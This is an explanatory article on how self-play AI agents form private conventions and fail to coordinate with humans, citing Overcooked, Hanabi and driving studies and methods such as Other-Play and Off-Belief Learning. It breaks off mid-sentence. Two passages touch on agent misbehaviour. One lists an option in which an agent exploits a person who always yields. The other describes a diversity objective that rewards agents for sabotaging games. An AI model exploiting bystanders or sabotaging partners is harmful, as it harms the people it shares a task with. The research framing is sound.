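# How AI agents should treat humans they cannot model or coordinate with

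## What it means to be trained with copies of oneself

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Some agents steer cars, some play cooperative games, and some run errands on a computer, and many work among people who never agreed on any rules with them. This causes little trouble when the agent predicts people well and shares their habits. It is harder when the agent predicts a person badly, doesn't share their habits, or has no time to agree on anything with them. Researchers have proposed five main answers for that case: the agent can learn to coordinate with anyone, give way, keep a margin for surprises, try to influence the person, or take whatever advantage is available. The problem is worst for agents that learned to cooperate by practising with copies of themselves, because this can give them habits nobody else has.

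### How self-play works

Self-play is training in which an agent's partners or opponents are copies of itself. The developer starts with a policy, usually a neural network, that takes in what the agent observes and gives a probability to each possible action. The network's settings are random at first, so the agent acts at random. In a simulator, this one policy controls every participant, such as both players of a card game or all the cars at a junction. The copies play a round, the simulator calculates the reward using a formula the developer wrote, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network's settings to make actions that led to more reward likelier. The updated policy then controls every participant in the next round, and the cycle repeats. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained driving agents this way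 for 20 billion simulation steps, about 63 years of simulated driving. They say self-play is appealing because the partner improves exactly as fast as the agent, so practice gets harder at the right pace, and because nobody has to collect data from people.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) defines self-play as a search for the pair of policies that maximizes J(A₁, A₂), the total reward the pair can expect with A₁ in the first seat and A₂ in the second. This objective doesn't include partners from outside the training run.

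Training an agent only with copies of itself does no harm in games like Go. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) explains why. If self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player gains by abandoning alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium strategy guarantees the same minimum result against any opponent. An opponent therefore gains nothing from unusual habits, but in a game that two players must win together, a partner's unusual habits make both do worse.

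### Why the copies settle on arbitrary conventions

A convention is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if both sides follow it. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out its conditions. Roughly, everyone follows a regularity, everyone expects the others to follow it, everyone wants general conformity as long as nearly everyone else conforms, and a different regularity could have worked instead. The last condition makes conventions arbitrary. Driving on the right is the usual example, since driving on the left would work just as well if everyone did it.

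Lewis was thinking of conventions within groups, but *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that a single individual can also form them, between past and future selves. A self-play agent falls between the two cases because it practises with many partners, all of which are copies of itself.

Lerer and Peysakhovich watched such conventions form. They trained ten agents on a grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 5 for hitting another agent, and repeated the training 20 times from scratch. In some runs the agents learned to drive on the left, and in others on the right. Agents did well with others that drove on the same side, but an agent placed among nine that drove on the opposite side did badly. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a speaker to point a listener to one of three landmarks using 20 meaningless symbols. The first landmark can have any of the 20 symbols,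 the second any of the remaining 19 and the third any of the remaining 18, which gives 6,840 equally good languages. Agents from separate runs could not understand each other.

Self-play can settle on a convention that is worse than the alternatives. In a hunting game where two agents could each gather plants safely or catch a stag together for five times the reward, none of Lerer and Peysakhovich's ordinary self-play runs learned to hunt. Hunting brings poor rewards while the partner is still unskilled, so the agents learn to gather plants and keep doing so.

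### The narrow gap

For example, an agent and a person might approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. They choose at the same moment whether to go or wait. The penalties are in arbitrary units.

| | Person goes | Person waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes | 100 each | agent 0, person 1 |
| Agent waits | agent 1, person 0 | 2 each |

Let p be the chance that the person goes. Going then costs the agent 100p on average. Waiting costs it 1 with probability p and 2 otherwise, which comes to 2 − p. Going is the better choice only when

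100p < 2 − p, that is, when p < 2/101, or about 2%.

If there is a 5% chance that the person goes, the agent's expected loss is 5 if it goes and 1.95 if it waits. At 50%, the expected losses are 50 and 1.5. The loss from waiting is never more than 2, so the agent needs to be very sure that the person will wait before it goes.

Suppose an agent is trained on this game with copies of itself, and each copy can see whether it is heading east or west. At the start every copy goes about half the time, far above the threshold, so all of them learn to wait. When both sides wait, each loses 2. Once the westbound copies happen to go less than 2% of the time, going becomes the better choice for the eastbound copies. They begin to go, which gives the westbound copies more reason to wait. The run ends with a private rule, "eastbound first", and each party loses 0.5 on average, the lowest the game allows.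 If the eastbound copies had dropped below 2% first, the rule would have been "westbound first", with the same average loss.

The person on the bridge has never heard of either rule. Suppose this person follows a different but sensible rule, that whoever arrives first goes first. If direction and order of arrival are unrelated, a quarter of the meetings end in a crash, because the agent is heading east and the person got there first, and another quarter end in a standoff. The average loss per party rises from 0.5 to 25.75. In training, the agent's partner almost never went when the agent was heading east, but this person goes half the time, which is about 25 times the threshold.

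### Three scores for an agent and its partners

Researchers compare such cases with three numbers. For the gap, take J to be minus the average cost to the two parties.

The self-play return is the score a policy gets with the partner it trained with:

SP(A) = J(A₁, A₂)

The cross-play return is the score when policies from two separate trainings, A and B, play together, averaged over who takes which seat:

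XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

Inter-seed cross-play is the average cross-play return over all pairs of different training runs of one method. The runs differ only in their seed, the number that starts the random number generator. With S runs,

IXP = [1 / (S(S − 1))] × the sum of XP(Aᵢ, Aⱼ) over all i ≠ j

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) uses these definitions, which are given here in simplified notation. An "eastbound first" agent has a self-play return of −0.5. Paired with a "westbound first" agent, it crashes in one seating and stands still in the other, for a cross-play return of −51. If ten runs learned each rule, the inter-seed average would be about −27. A large gap between self-play and cross-play scores is the usual sign of private conventions. *ConventionPlay* (2026) also infers which conventions policies follow from the scores of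 all pairings, treating policies that score well together as following compatible conventions.

The gap in real systems can be as stark as in the toy example. Hu and colleagues trained agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints. Agents trained with one leading method averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their own training partners, but 2.52 when paired with separately trained agents, some of which also differed in network design. In one pairing, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

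Self-play often produces arbitrary conventions, but they are not inevitable. In *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found that a strong reward for randomness during training, removed afterwards, can greatly raise inter-seed cross-play, the score when agents from separate training runs are paired. The reward pushes the policy to treat mirror-image situations alike, which hurts performance where only the asymmetry helps. For example, two agents at the gap that must ignore direction, and have nothing else to go by, cannot get their average cost below about 1.98. Coding agents, language models that write and test a policy as program code, also do far better than plain self-play. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) report that in one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked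 V2, plain self-play scored 194 with its own partner and −30 across runs, while policies written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 and 218. The instructions asked for policies that would work with strangers, though the feedback came only from self-play.

A good inter-seed score does not show how well agents will coordinate with people, which has to be measured separately. Chirra and colleagues call it necessary but insufficient for coordinating with strangers: a method whose own runs fail together is unlikely to work with anyone else, but runs can work well together and still fail with everyone else. Wolski and colleagues varied the code of a single method in the card game Yokai and found almost no loss, with scores of 4.85 across implementations and 4.89 within them. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), five separately trained self-play drivers did about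 as well with each other as with their own copies. Yet Cornelisse and colleagues show a plain self-play car threading gaps between other vehicles where a car trained with some human data waits. Cars that all drove like the self-play car would pass every cross-play test and still alarm a person they met on the road.

### Three ways to fail with a person

The phrase "cannot model or coordinate with" covers three failures, each with its own remedy. The failures correspond loosely to problems that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists for agents with a common objective.

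The agent may predict the person badly. If it puts the chance of the person going at the gap at 1% when the true figure is 10%, it goes and loses 10 on average, where waiting would have lost 1.9. Self-play makes this error more likely, because copies weigh a crash as heavily as the agent does and people may not. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of a real self-driving vehicle. The vehicle's program counted a collision as 100 seconds of lost time, but a value of 3 seconds best fitted the walkers' behaviour. With a crash loss of 3 in the table above, the threshold for going rises from 2% to 50%. The study shows how boldly people may move when they feel safe, but its figure is no guide to real traffic, because the vehicle crept at 0.2 metres per second and a safety passenger could stop it at once.

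A second possibility is that the two share no convention, which can happen even when both are competent and want the same thing. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American rules for emergency vehicles (pull over to the right) and another on Indian ones (pull over to the left). Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained versions. Better statistics about people do not solve this problem alone. An agent may know that exactly half of all drivers decide who goes first by order of arrival and half by vehicle size, and still not know which kind of driver it is facing.

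There may also be no time to agree. Hammond and colleagues point out that two parties who want the same outcome and can talk can coordinate easily if one announces what it will do and the other adapts. At the bridge, one can wave the other across. When they must act quickly, or when a signal is hard to send or read, each has to rely on the expectations and habits it already has.

### Shared goals, mixed motives and bystanders

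Hanabi is a shared-goal situation, meaning both players rank every possible outcome identically. Hammond and colleagues note that this is rare between humans, since even teammates care who scores the winning point. Most dealings are mixed-motive situations, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Cornelisse and colleagues call driving mixed-motive, while Hammond and colleagues treat two cars on one road as having nearly identical goals, because a collision would hurt both far more than overtaking could help either. Both descriptions fit the gap. The agent and the person agree entirely about avoiding the crash and the standoff, but disagree about who should take the loss of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an impure coordination problem, giving the example of a dropped phone call where each side would rather the other paid to ring back.

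Because of that one unit of disagreement, an agent that predicts the person well can hurt them at the gap, whereas in Hanabi better prediction helps both players. If the agent knows the person will always wait, it can leave them with the worse outcome every time.

How an agent should treat a person also depends on whether that person is a principal or a bystander. A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, such as the passenger in the car or the company that runs it. The driver coming the other way is a bystander, who gave the agent no instructions and may never have agreed to share a road with it. A duty to obey principals therefore does not settle how to treat bystanders, and obeying a principal can conflict with treating a bystander well, as when a passenger in a hurry wants the car to push through. The 2% threshold counts only the losses on the agent's side.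 An agent that gave the other driver's losses equal weight would go only below a threshold of 3/202, about 1.5%. The two thresholds are close because the crash is by far the largest loss in both calculations. The choice of whose losses to count matters more when the stakes are mostly about who waits.

### What the five views would have the agent do at the gap

1. Train the agent to coordinate with anyone: it should have practised so widely that it can recognise the rule this person follows, or fall back on one that strangers are likely to share, and play its part.
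2. Give way: the agent should wait and let the person go first, whatever its own rule prescribes.
3. Keep a caution margin: the agent should slow down, stop short of the gap, and go only if the person's chance of going would stay under 2% even with a sizeable error in the estimate.
4. Act assertively: the agent should move towards the gap early and visibly, so that the person sees it coming and waits.
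5. Take the advantage: if the agent can tell that this person nearly always waits, it may go every time and leave the person to pay the 1, even though taking turns would cost each of them 0.5 on average.

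## How self-play agents perform with human partners

If self-play leaves an agent with habits nobody else has, the agent should score well with its copies and badly with people. Researchers have tested this mainly in the kitchen game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi, where players share a goal. A low score in these games comes from poor coordination or lack of skill, which are hard to tell apart, and not from one player holding out for a better deal.

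### The Overcooked kitchens

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step, a cook can move one square, stand still, or use whatever is in front of it.

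There are five kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is closer to some jobs than the other cook is. Coordination Ring is a loop, so cooks who walk around it in opposite directions block each other. In Forced Coordination, the cooks stand in separate areas and neither can make a soup alone. Counter Circuit is a longer loop, where passing onions over the middle counter is quicker than carrying them around.

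Carroll and colleagues also needed a human proxy, a program that stands in for people in training or testing. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a small network to imitate the players by estimating how likely a person was to take each action in a given situation. They made two proxies from separate halves of the recordings, one for agents to practise with and one for the test. The proxies sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so an added rule made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

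The self-play agents scored very well with their own copies. With the test proxy they scored far lower, and struggled to match a program that imitated people. Agents that had practised with the training proxy did much better. Some of the drop was unavoidable, because the proxy cooks less well than a trained agent. To find out how much, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the test proxy and used its score as a realistic maximum. The self-play agents scored well below it.

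Sixty people then played, each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agents that had practised with the proxy beat self-play in three kitchens and roughly matched it in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the effect was weaker than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues had excluded games in which the player mostly got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games included, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

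Carroll and colleagues suggest that the effect shrank because people adapt. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent carrying a soup kept trying to step right and then down, even when a person stood in the way and going down first would have worked. People noticed this and kept out of its way, but the proxy could not learn to do so. An agent's score with a real person therefore partly measures how well that person works around the agent.

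For this reason, a proxy that never learns can make an agent look worse than it would with people. It can also make an agent look better, because the proxy behaves in fewer ways than people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compares the share of onions and deliveries handled by each person in the 2019 recordings with the share handled by proxies based on those recordings, and finds that the proxies did not cover the full range of human play.

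### Later studies with people

Larger and better-controlled studies have confirmed that plain self-play agents make poor partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021), 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained by several methods, and earned 10 cents a dish. Teams with a self-play agent delivered significantly fewer dishes than teams with an agent that had practised with a human proxy. Agents that had practised with a varied set of artificial partners did better still.

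The shortfall is clearest in Coordination Ring, where *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) tested four agents with 25 people. The average score was 2.08 with the self-play agent and 3.25 with an expert human partner. The best agent, which had learned from a deliberately varied set of conventions, reached 3.68, so a machine can be a good partner in this game.

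These self-play agents had all trained in the kitchens where they later played with people. Carroll and colleagues wondered whether training in many kitchens would teach an agent more general habits. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which self-play across many computer-generated kitchens produced better partners for people. Its own study, with 73 people, included such an agent but no plain self-play agent trained in a single kitchen. The single-kitchen methods failed in a separate test that paired them with other agents in 100 unfamiliar kitchens. The poor results from 2019 therefore reflect training in a single kitchen as well as training with copies of the same agent.

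### Why the first kitchens were too easy a test

Overcooked became one of the standard tests of coordination with strangers; Zhang and colleagues count over 700 papers that use it. But a low score in Overcooked often has little to do with conventions. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) showed this in *OvercookedV2* by changing only the positions from which agents started practising. They trained ten agents separately, let them play each other occasionally, and saved every tenth position from those games. Each agent then practised from the saved positions, still only with a copy of itself, so no two agents could work out a shared rule. The table gives their average scores.

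| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own partner | Ordinary self-play: other runs | Varied starts: own partner | Varied starts: other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two of the kitchens, ordinary self-play agents scored about as well with partners from other training runs as with their own. In Counter Circuit, they lost more than 100 points, or about five soups, with partners from other runs, and training from varied starting positions recovered most of that loss. In Forced Coordination, the same training closed almost the whole gap. The agents had mostly been failing because an unfamiliar partner's slightly different route or timing put them in positions they had never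 seen.

Gessler and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. The button lights an odd- or even-numbered bulb depending on the animal, so Bob can work out the answer whichever button Alice presses, and they don't need a convention. But a Bob who practised with one Alice has only seen the bulbs for her favourite buttons, and guesses badly when a new Alice prefers others. A Bob who practised with an Alice who pressed buttons at random gets a perfect score with everyone.

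Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap comes largely from unfamiliar positions. This explanation is convincing for Forced Coordination but less so for Coordination Ring, where a gap of 71 points remained. Both directions of travel around the ring are equally good, so some of that remaining gap may well come from conflicting conventions.

In the Cramped Room kitchen, separately trained agents lose almost no performance when paired with each other, but a person can still get an agent stuck. Gessler and colleagues did this to the agents that Carroll's team had released by leaving plates on several counters. The agents stood in corners or kept putting down an onion and picking it up again.

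### What Overcooked V2 added

Gessler and colleagues designed Overcooked V2 so that familiarity with the kitchen would not be enough. Each cook sees only the squares nearby. There are several ingredients and recipes. A sign shows which recipe to cook, but in the new test kitchens only one cook can read it. That cook has to communicate the recipe through actions, such as moving in a certain way or leaving an item on a counter. In some kitchens a cook can also press a button that shows the recipe to both, but pressing it loses points.

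The hardest kitchens have no such button. The cooks must build a code as they play, using only feedback on whether each delivery was correct. Suppose one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other guesses which recipe it stands for. If the delivery succeeds, both can use the onion as the sign for that recipe from then on. Strangers can do this if both are willing to experiment, but a self-play agent arrives with a finished code from training.

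On the simpler of these kitchens, plain self-play scored 145 with its own partner and −81 with partners from other training runs. Scores can fall below zero because wrong deliveries lose points. Practice from varied positions hardly helped, raising the scores to 161 and −55, so this gap does come from conventions. In recordings of the V2 games, self-play agents used an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal, and a partner from another run either stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish.

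Unfamiliar positions still affect scores in some V2 kitchens. In one where cooks have to infer the recipe from what their partner puts in the pot, varied starts raised the score across runs from 36 to 112. Chirra and colleagues report that coding agents again do far better than plain self-play, with their policies scoring between 155 and 172 across runs in the kitchen with the −81 score. All these scores come from agents playing with other agents.

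### Hanabi

Hanabi depends far more on conventions than the kitchens do. The team tries to play cards numbered 1 to 5 in ascending order in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited supply of hints to point out every card of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. The game ends after three mistakes, with a score of zero in the studies here. Because hints are scarce, good players use each one to convey more than its literal meaning. Many players on hanab.live learn a published set of such meanings, the H-group conventions, whereas self-play agents invent their own.

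Testing Hanabi agents with people is slow and expensive, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built bots to stand in for human players, using 101,096 two-player games from that website. They first trained a network to imitate the players, then improved it through self-play while a policy copied from human data, called a human anchor, pulled its choices towards human ones. In unseen games, the bots' top-ranked move matched the person's move 63% of the time. They left testing the bots with real people for later work, so an agent's score with the bots is only indirect evidence of how it would perform with people.

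Chirra and colleagues used these bots and the Will-Hanabi bot, which a member of the Hanabi community wrote to follow the H-group conventions. They tested plain self-play agents and agents trained with the strong reward for randomness that makes separate runs compatible.

| Partner | Plain self-play | Self-play with a reward for randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Own training partner | 24.53 | 24.48 |
| Agents from other runs | 15.63 | 24.43 |
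| Bots trained on human games | 13.60 | 11.64 |
| Will-Hanabi bot | 3.96 | 4.41 |

Weak partners do not explain the low scores. When paired with themselves, the bots trained on human games average 23.80 and the Will-Hanabi bot averages 21.05, while pairs of people average 23.37 in the games that Dizdarević and colleagues released. Scores for plain self-play vary with the training run. One agent that Dizdarević and colleagues tested averaged 10.16 with their bots. Its median score was 14, well above its average, which suggests that a good number of games ended at zero.

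People also find it hard to play Hanabi with strangers. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), experts with more than 500 hours of play joined partners of varying skill under random usernames. Two agents trained with human data outscored the experts overall, though the experts did better when paired with each other. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, since many advanced players mostly play with people they know and can discuss strategy with afterwards. Still, an agent's score with strangers should be compared with what a person would score with strangers, not with the roughly 24 points the agent gets with a copy of itself.

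### Which failures come from conventions

Misread signals are the clearest case of failure with human partners. The right-hand column of the Hanabi table shows agents that agree almost perfectly with other runs of their own method but fail with partners that play like people, because they don't know the conventions people use. Chirra and colleagues came close to isolating this cause. Policies written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot, and 20.25 when the model had also received a description of the H-group conventions.

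A convention can cause trouble even when agents have nothing to signal. Zhang and colleagues used a game with two goals, in which two agents earn a reward only when they stand on the same one. Self-play agents trained on many goal positions did well with new positions but worse with a new partner, who might favour the other goal.

Agents block people's paths partly because of their conventions and partly because they fail to adapt. In Coordination Ring, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents that expected traffic to flow one way for each part of the job and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. The preferred direction is a convention, but pushing on after several collisions is a failure to adapt, which would be a fault in an agent with any convention. Players in the study by Strouse and colleagues had the same complaint. One wrote that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck'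 until I moved out of their way".

A self-play agent may perform poorly even with people who share its convention most of the time. Sarkar and colleagues took the situations that arose between their best agent and its 25 human partners and sorted them by the convention they fitted. For 20 of the players, the most common match was the convention of the plain self-play agent, yet that agent had the lowest average score of the four tested. The reason may be that nobody followed one convention perfectly, and a self-play agent has had little practice with partners who depart from its convention. This evidence is indirect, since people may have played differently with the best agent than with the self-play one.

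In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents of Carroll and colleagues used only the top pot, and would stand waiting for a soup from it while the person filled the other one. This problem also has two parts. Choosing the top pot is an arbitrary habit, and the agents also failed to adapt to their partner, since an agent that could adapt would see the second pot filling up and go there.

Much of the remaining trouble is that self-play agents play poorly with weaker partners. Strouse and colleagues found that people spend much of a game standing still, which fully trained agents rarely do, so a self-play agent gets little practice with it. They also compared two agents that had trained with the finished partners from 32 separate self-play runs. Both saw the same finished conventions, but the second agent also trained with untrained and half-trained versions of those partners. With a human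 proxy, the first agent's team delivered 4.7 dishes a game and the second's 10.6. With an untrained partner, the figures were 1.0 and 8.6. The second agent also did significantly better with real people. Beginners leave the kitchen in unusual states, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a partner's low skill from that of unfamiliar positions. But it shows that an agent can meet many conventions in training and still be a poor partner for someone who plays them badly.

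## First view: train the agent to coordinate with anyone

The people in those experiments stood still, walked around the kitchen the other way or gave a hint its ordinary meaning. None of this was very strange, but the agents failed because they had seldom encountered such behaviour in training. On the first view, a person is hard to coordinate with only because the developer trained the agent with too few kinds of partner, and wider training should produce an agent that works with people it has never met. Researchers use the term zero-shot coordination for cooperating well with a new partner without practising together first.

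The best evidence for this view is that changing only an agent's training partners changes how well it does with people. Strouse and colleagues compared Overcooked agents that had the same network design and learning algorithm. The agent that had practised with the most varied artificial partners did best with people, who also preferred it to every other agent. So an agent could learn to work with these people without recordings of human play.

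Developers have widened training by stopping the agent from forming private habits and by having it practise with partners with many different habits. In 2026 they also began using language models to write the agent's policy.

### Other-Play

Copies that maximize J(A₁, A₂), the self-play score, can agree on anything, including rules based on labels that don't matter, such as "always hint blue first". Hu and colleagues designed Other-Play to make such rules useless. It maximizes

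the average of J(A₁, φ(A₂)) over all relabellings φ.

A relabelling swaps names without changing the game. In Hanabi, for instance, swapping red and blue everywhere doesn't change the rules or the score. During training, each copy of the agent sees the colours shuffled differently, so one copy's convention about blue cards means something different to its partner and doesn't improve their score.

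Hu and colleagues explain the idea with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, they win what it pays. Otherwise they get nothing. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the last pays 0.9.

| | With its own training partner | With a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1 | about 0.11 |
| Other-Play | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Self-play settles on one of the nine better levers, because those pay the most when the agent's partner is a copy of itself. A separately trained agent matches that choice only one time in nine. Other-Play instead picks the 0.9 lever, which self-play would never choose. Its training relabels the partner's levers, so a better lever could become any of the nine, and always pulling the same one is worth only 1/9 in training too. The 0.9 lever is the only one with its payoff, so relabelling doesn't move it. Mixing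 the two choices doesn't help, because an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q expects 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9, which is highest when q = 1.

Adding Other-Play to a leading Hanabi method raised its average score with separately trained partners from 2.52 to 15.32. For a version that also learned to predict which cards were playable, it raised the average from 17.65 to 22.07. Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent. Teams kept their points even if they lost all three lives. People averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 and lost all their lives in 85% of games. Testing the self-play agent with agents from other training runs would not have predicted this gap, since it averaged 20.99 with them.

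The designer has to list the relabellings in advance, and Other-Play doesn't rule out conventions that depend on anything else. One of the Other-Play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which shuffling the colours cannot prevent. The same problem arises at the one-lane bridge. Listing the swap of east and west rules out both "eastbound first" and "westbound first", but an agent that can see who arrived first can use that instead. "First to arrive goes first" and "last to arrive goes first" are equally good in the table of losses, so Other-Play could settle on either one, although only the first is familiar to people.

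If the designer lists every swap, the agent may have no basis for choosing. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) show this in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game in which two players must pick the same card out of five. When colours and positions are shuffled, Other-Play agents have no reason to prefer any card. Two people would look at a card, notice where the other was looking, and settle on the same one. Benintendi and colleagues imitate this by giving each agent a map of what its partner's network was attending to one step earlier, and by training it to attend to objects the partner will attend to next. This method gave the best scores when agents from separate training runs were paired in the card game, a foraging game and one kitchen of Overcooked V2. A human partner has no such map to share, so the agent would need a substitute such as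 eye tracking.

Other-Play also assumes that the partner has a designer who faces the same problem. Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too. But people haven't trained with Other-Play, and they use the labels that it discards. For example, many people faced with ten levers in a row might pull the first.

### Off-Belief Learning

Private signals depend on one player drawing conclusions from another's choices. Suppose a Hanabi player points out that a partner's card is green. The rules guarantee that this is true. If the two have agreed to point out colours only on playable cards, the partner can also conclude that the card is playable, but a stranger who draws that conclusion may be wrong. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) proposes a training method that keeps the information the rules guarantee and drops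 what players infer from each other's choices.

At every step, the agent works out the value of its options on two assumptions. It treats all past actions as if they came from a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts at random, and all future actions as coming from π₁, the policy it is now learning. After a history h, the value of its position is

V(h) = the sum over situations s of P(s | h, π₀) × V₁(s)

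where P(s | h, π₀) is the chance that s is the true situation if everybody so far had followed π₀, and V₁(s) is the score to expect from s if everybody follows π₁ from then on.

A small guessing game shows why this stops private signals. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, each equally likely, and Bob has to guess. Alice can signal with a light bulb at no cost, pay 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for a reward of 1. A right guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses 10, and Bob can decline to guess for 0.5. Let r be the chance that a random player switches the light on. Because a random player ignores the pet, r is the same for cats and dogs, and Bob's estimate after seeing the light is

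P(cat | light on) = ½r / (½r + ½r) = ½.

The light gives Bob no information, so Alice gains nothing by using it. Removing the barrier still lets Bob see the pet for himself, and scores 10 − 5 = 5. The Off-Belief agents all learned to remove the barrier and scored 5 with every separately trained partner. Self-play agents learned to use the light and scored 10 with about half of their partners and −10 with the rest.

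Hu and colleagues prove that the method yields only one policy once π₀ and a setting for randomness are fixed, so separate runs should agree apart from training errors. Researchers can also repeat the procedure. A level 2 agent treats past actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them, so it can draw modest conclusions from them. For example, if its partner passes up an apparently good move, the partner probably knows a reason not to make it.

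| Hanabi partner | Other-Play | Off-Belief, level 1 | Off-Belief, level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own training partner | 24.14 | 20.92 | 24.10 |
| Agents from other runs | 21.77 | 20.85 | 23.76 |
| Bot imitating human games | 8.55 | 13.56 | 16.76 |

The level 1 column shows that agents can score nearly 21 out of 25 with almost no conventions. The bottom row matters more for the first view because it suggests that reading a partner's moves cautiously also helps with partners who play somewhat like people. In a later test by Chirra and colleagues, level 4 agents averaged 19.70 with the bots trained on human games, but only 5.19 with the Will-Hanabi bot, whose H-group conventions they had never learned.

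Off-Belief Learning also needs players to take turns. If both move at once and the game then ends, there are no past actions to reinterpret, so the method is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues get around this by ordering simultaneous moves and hiding the earlier one from the later player. At the bridge, the later player would assume a 50% chance that the other had gone, and would wait. The earlier player, knowing this, would go. The designer chooses which player counts as "earlier", so the method would introduce an arbitrary convention that the person in the other car wouldn't know.

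### Practising with many partners

A developer can also expose the agent to many private habits instead of trying to remove them. Strouse and colleagues did this with a two-stage method called Fictitious Co-Play.

1. The developer trains 32 self-play agents separately, changing only the random seed. Three versions of each go into a pool: one from before training, one from when it earned half its final reward, and the finished agent. That makes 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill.
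2. The developer freezes the pool and trains a new agent with partners drawn from it at random. The new agent maximizes the average of J(A, B) over all partners B in the pool.

Frozen partners never adjust, so the new agent has to do all the adapting. The effect was visible in kitchens with two pots, where people and the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both pots about equally, while the other agents strongly preferred one. As long as the pool included the half-trained versions, also varying the partners' network design brought no further improvement.

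The method leaves it to chance whether the pool contains the habits that matter. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a game in which four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must reach four different destinations, which they can share out in 24 ways. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 987 with their own copies but only 236 with separately trained agents. Kang and colleagues produced more varied partners by penalizing each one for going near randomly chosen positions, which forced it to find another way to do the task. Agents that practised with these partners scored 982 and 957 in the same two tests.

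Sarkar and colleagues look for differences that actually cause trouble. Two cooks who take different routes to the same pot may look different while getting along perfectly well. The method therefore adds conventions one at a time and rewards each new convention N for working well with itself and badly with E, the most compatible of the earlier ones:

J(N, N) − α × J(N, E)

where α sets how much the second part counts.

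On its own, this formula rewards sabotage. An agent can put a plate in an odd place at the start, check whether its partner picks it up, and ruin the game if the partner doesn't. Its convention then scores badly with E even if the two strategies are otherwise the same. Sarkar and colleagues prevent this by starting some practice games with a mixture of moves from both kinds of pairing, then switching without notice to ordinary self-play, where sabotage loses points. In a test game on a narrow beam, agents trained without this safeguard stepped off the edge in 16% of games with an unfamiliar partner, while agents trained with it never did. The agent that did better with people in Coordination Ring than an expert human partner did was trained on the resulting conventions.

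All these partners are still trained to get the highest score, but people may have other goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* shows this problem in a kitchen that accepts soups made of three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are further away, so onion soup is the better choice, and every partner in the Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to cook only that. The final agent therefore never trained with a partner that made tomato soup. When a person put tomatoes in a pot, the agent added an onion, and the mixed soup was worthless.

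The remedy in that study is to give the practice partners hidden preferences. Each partner's private reward is a weighted sum of events:

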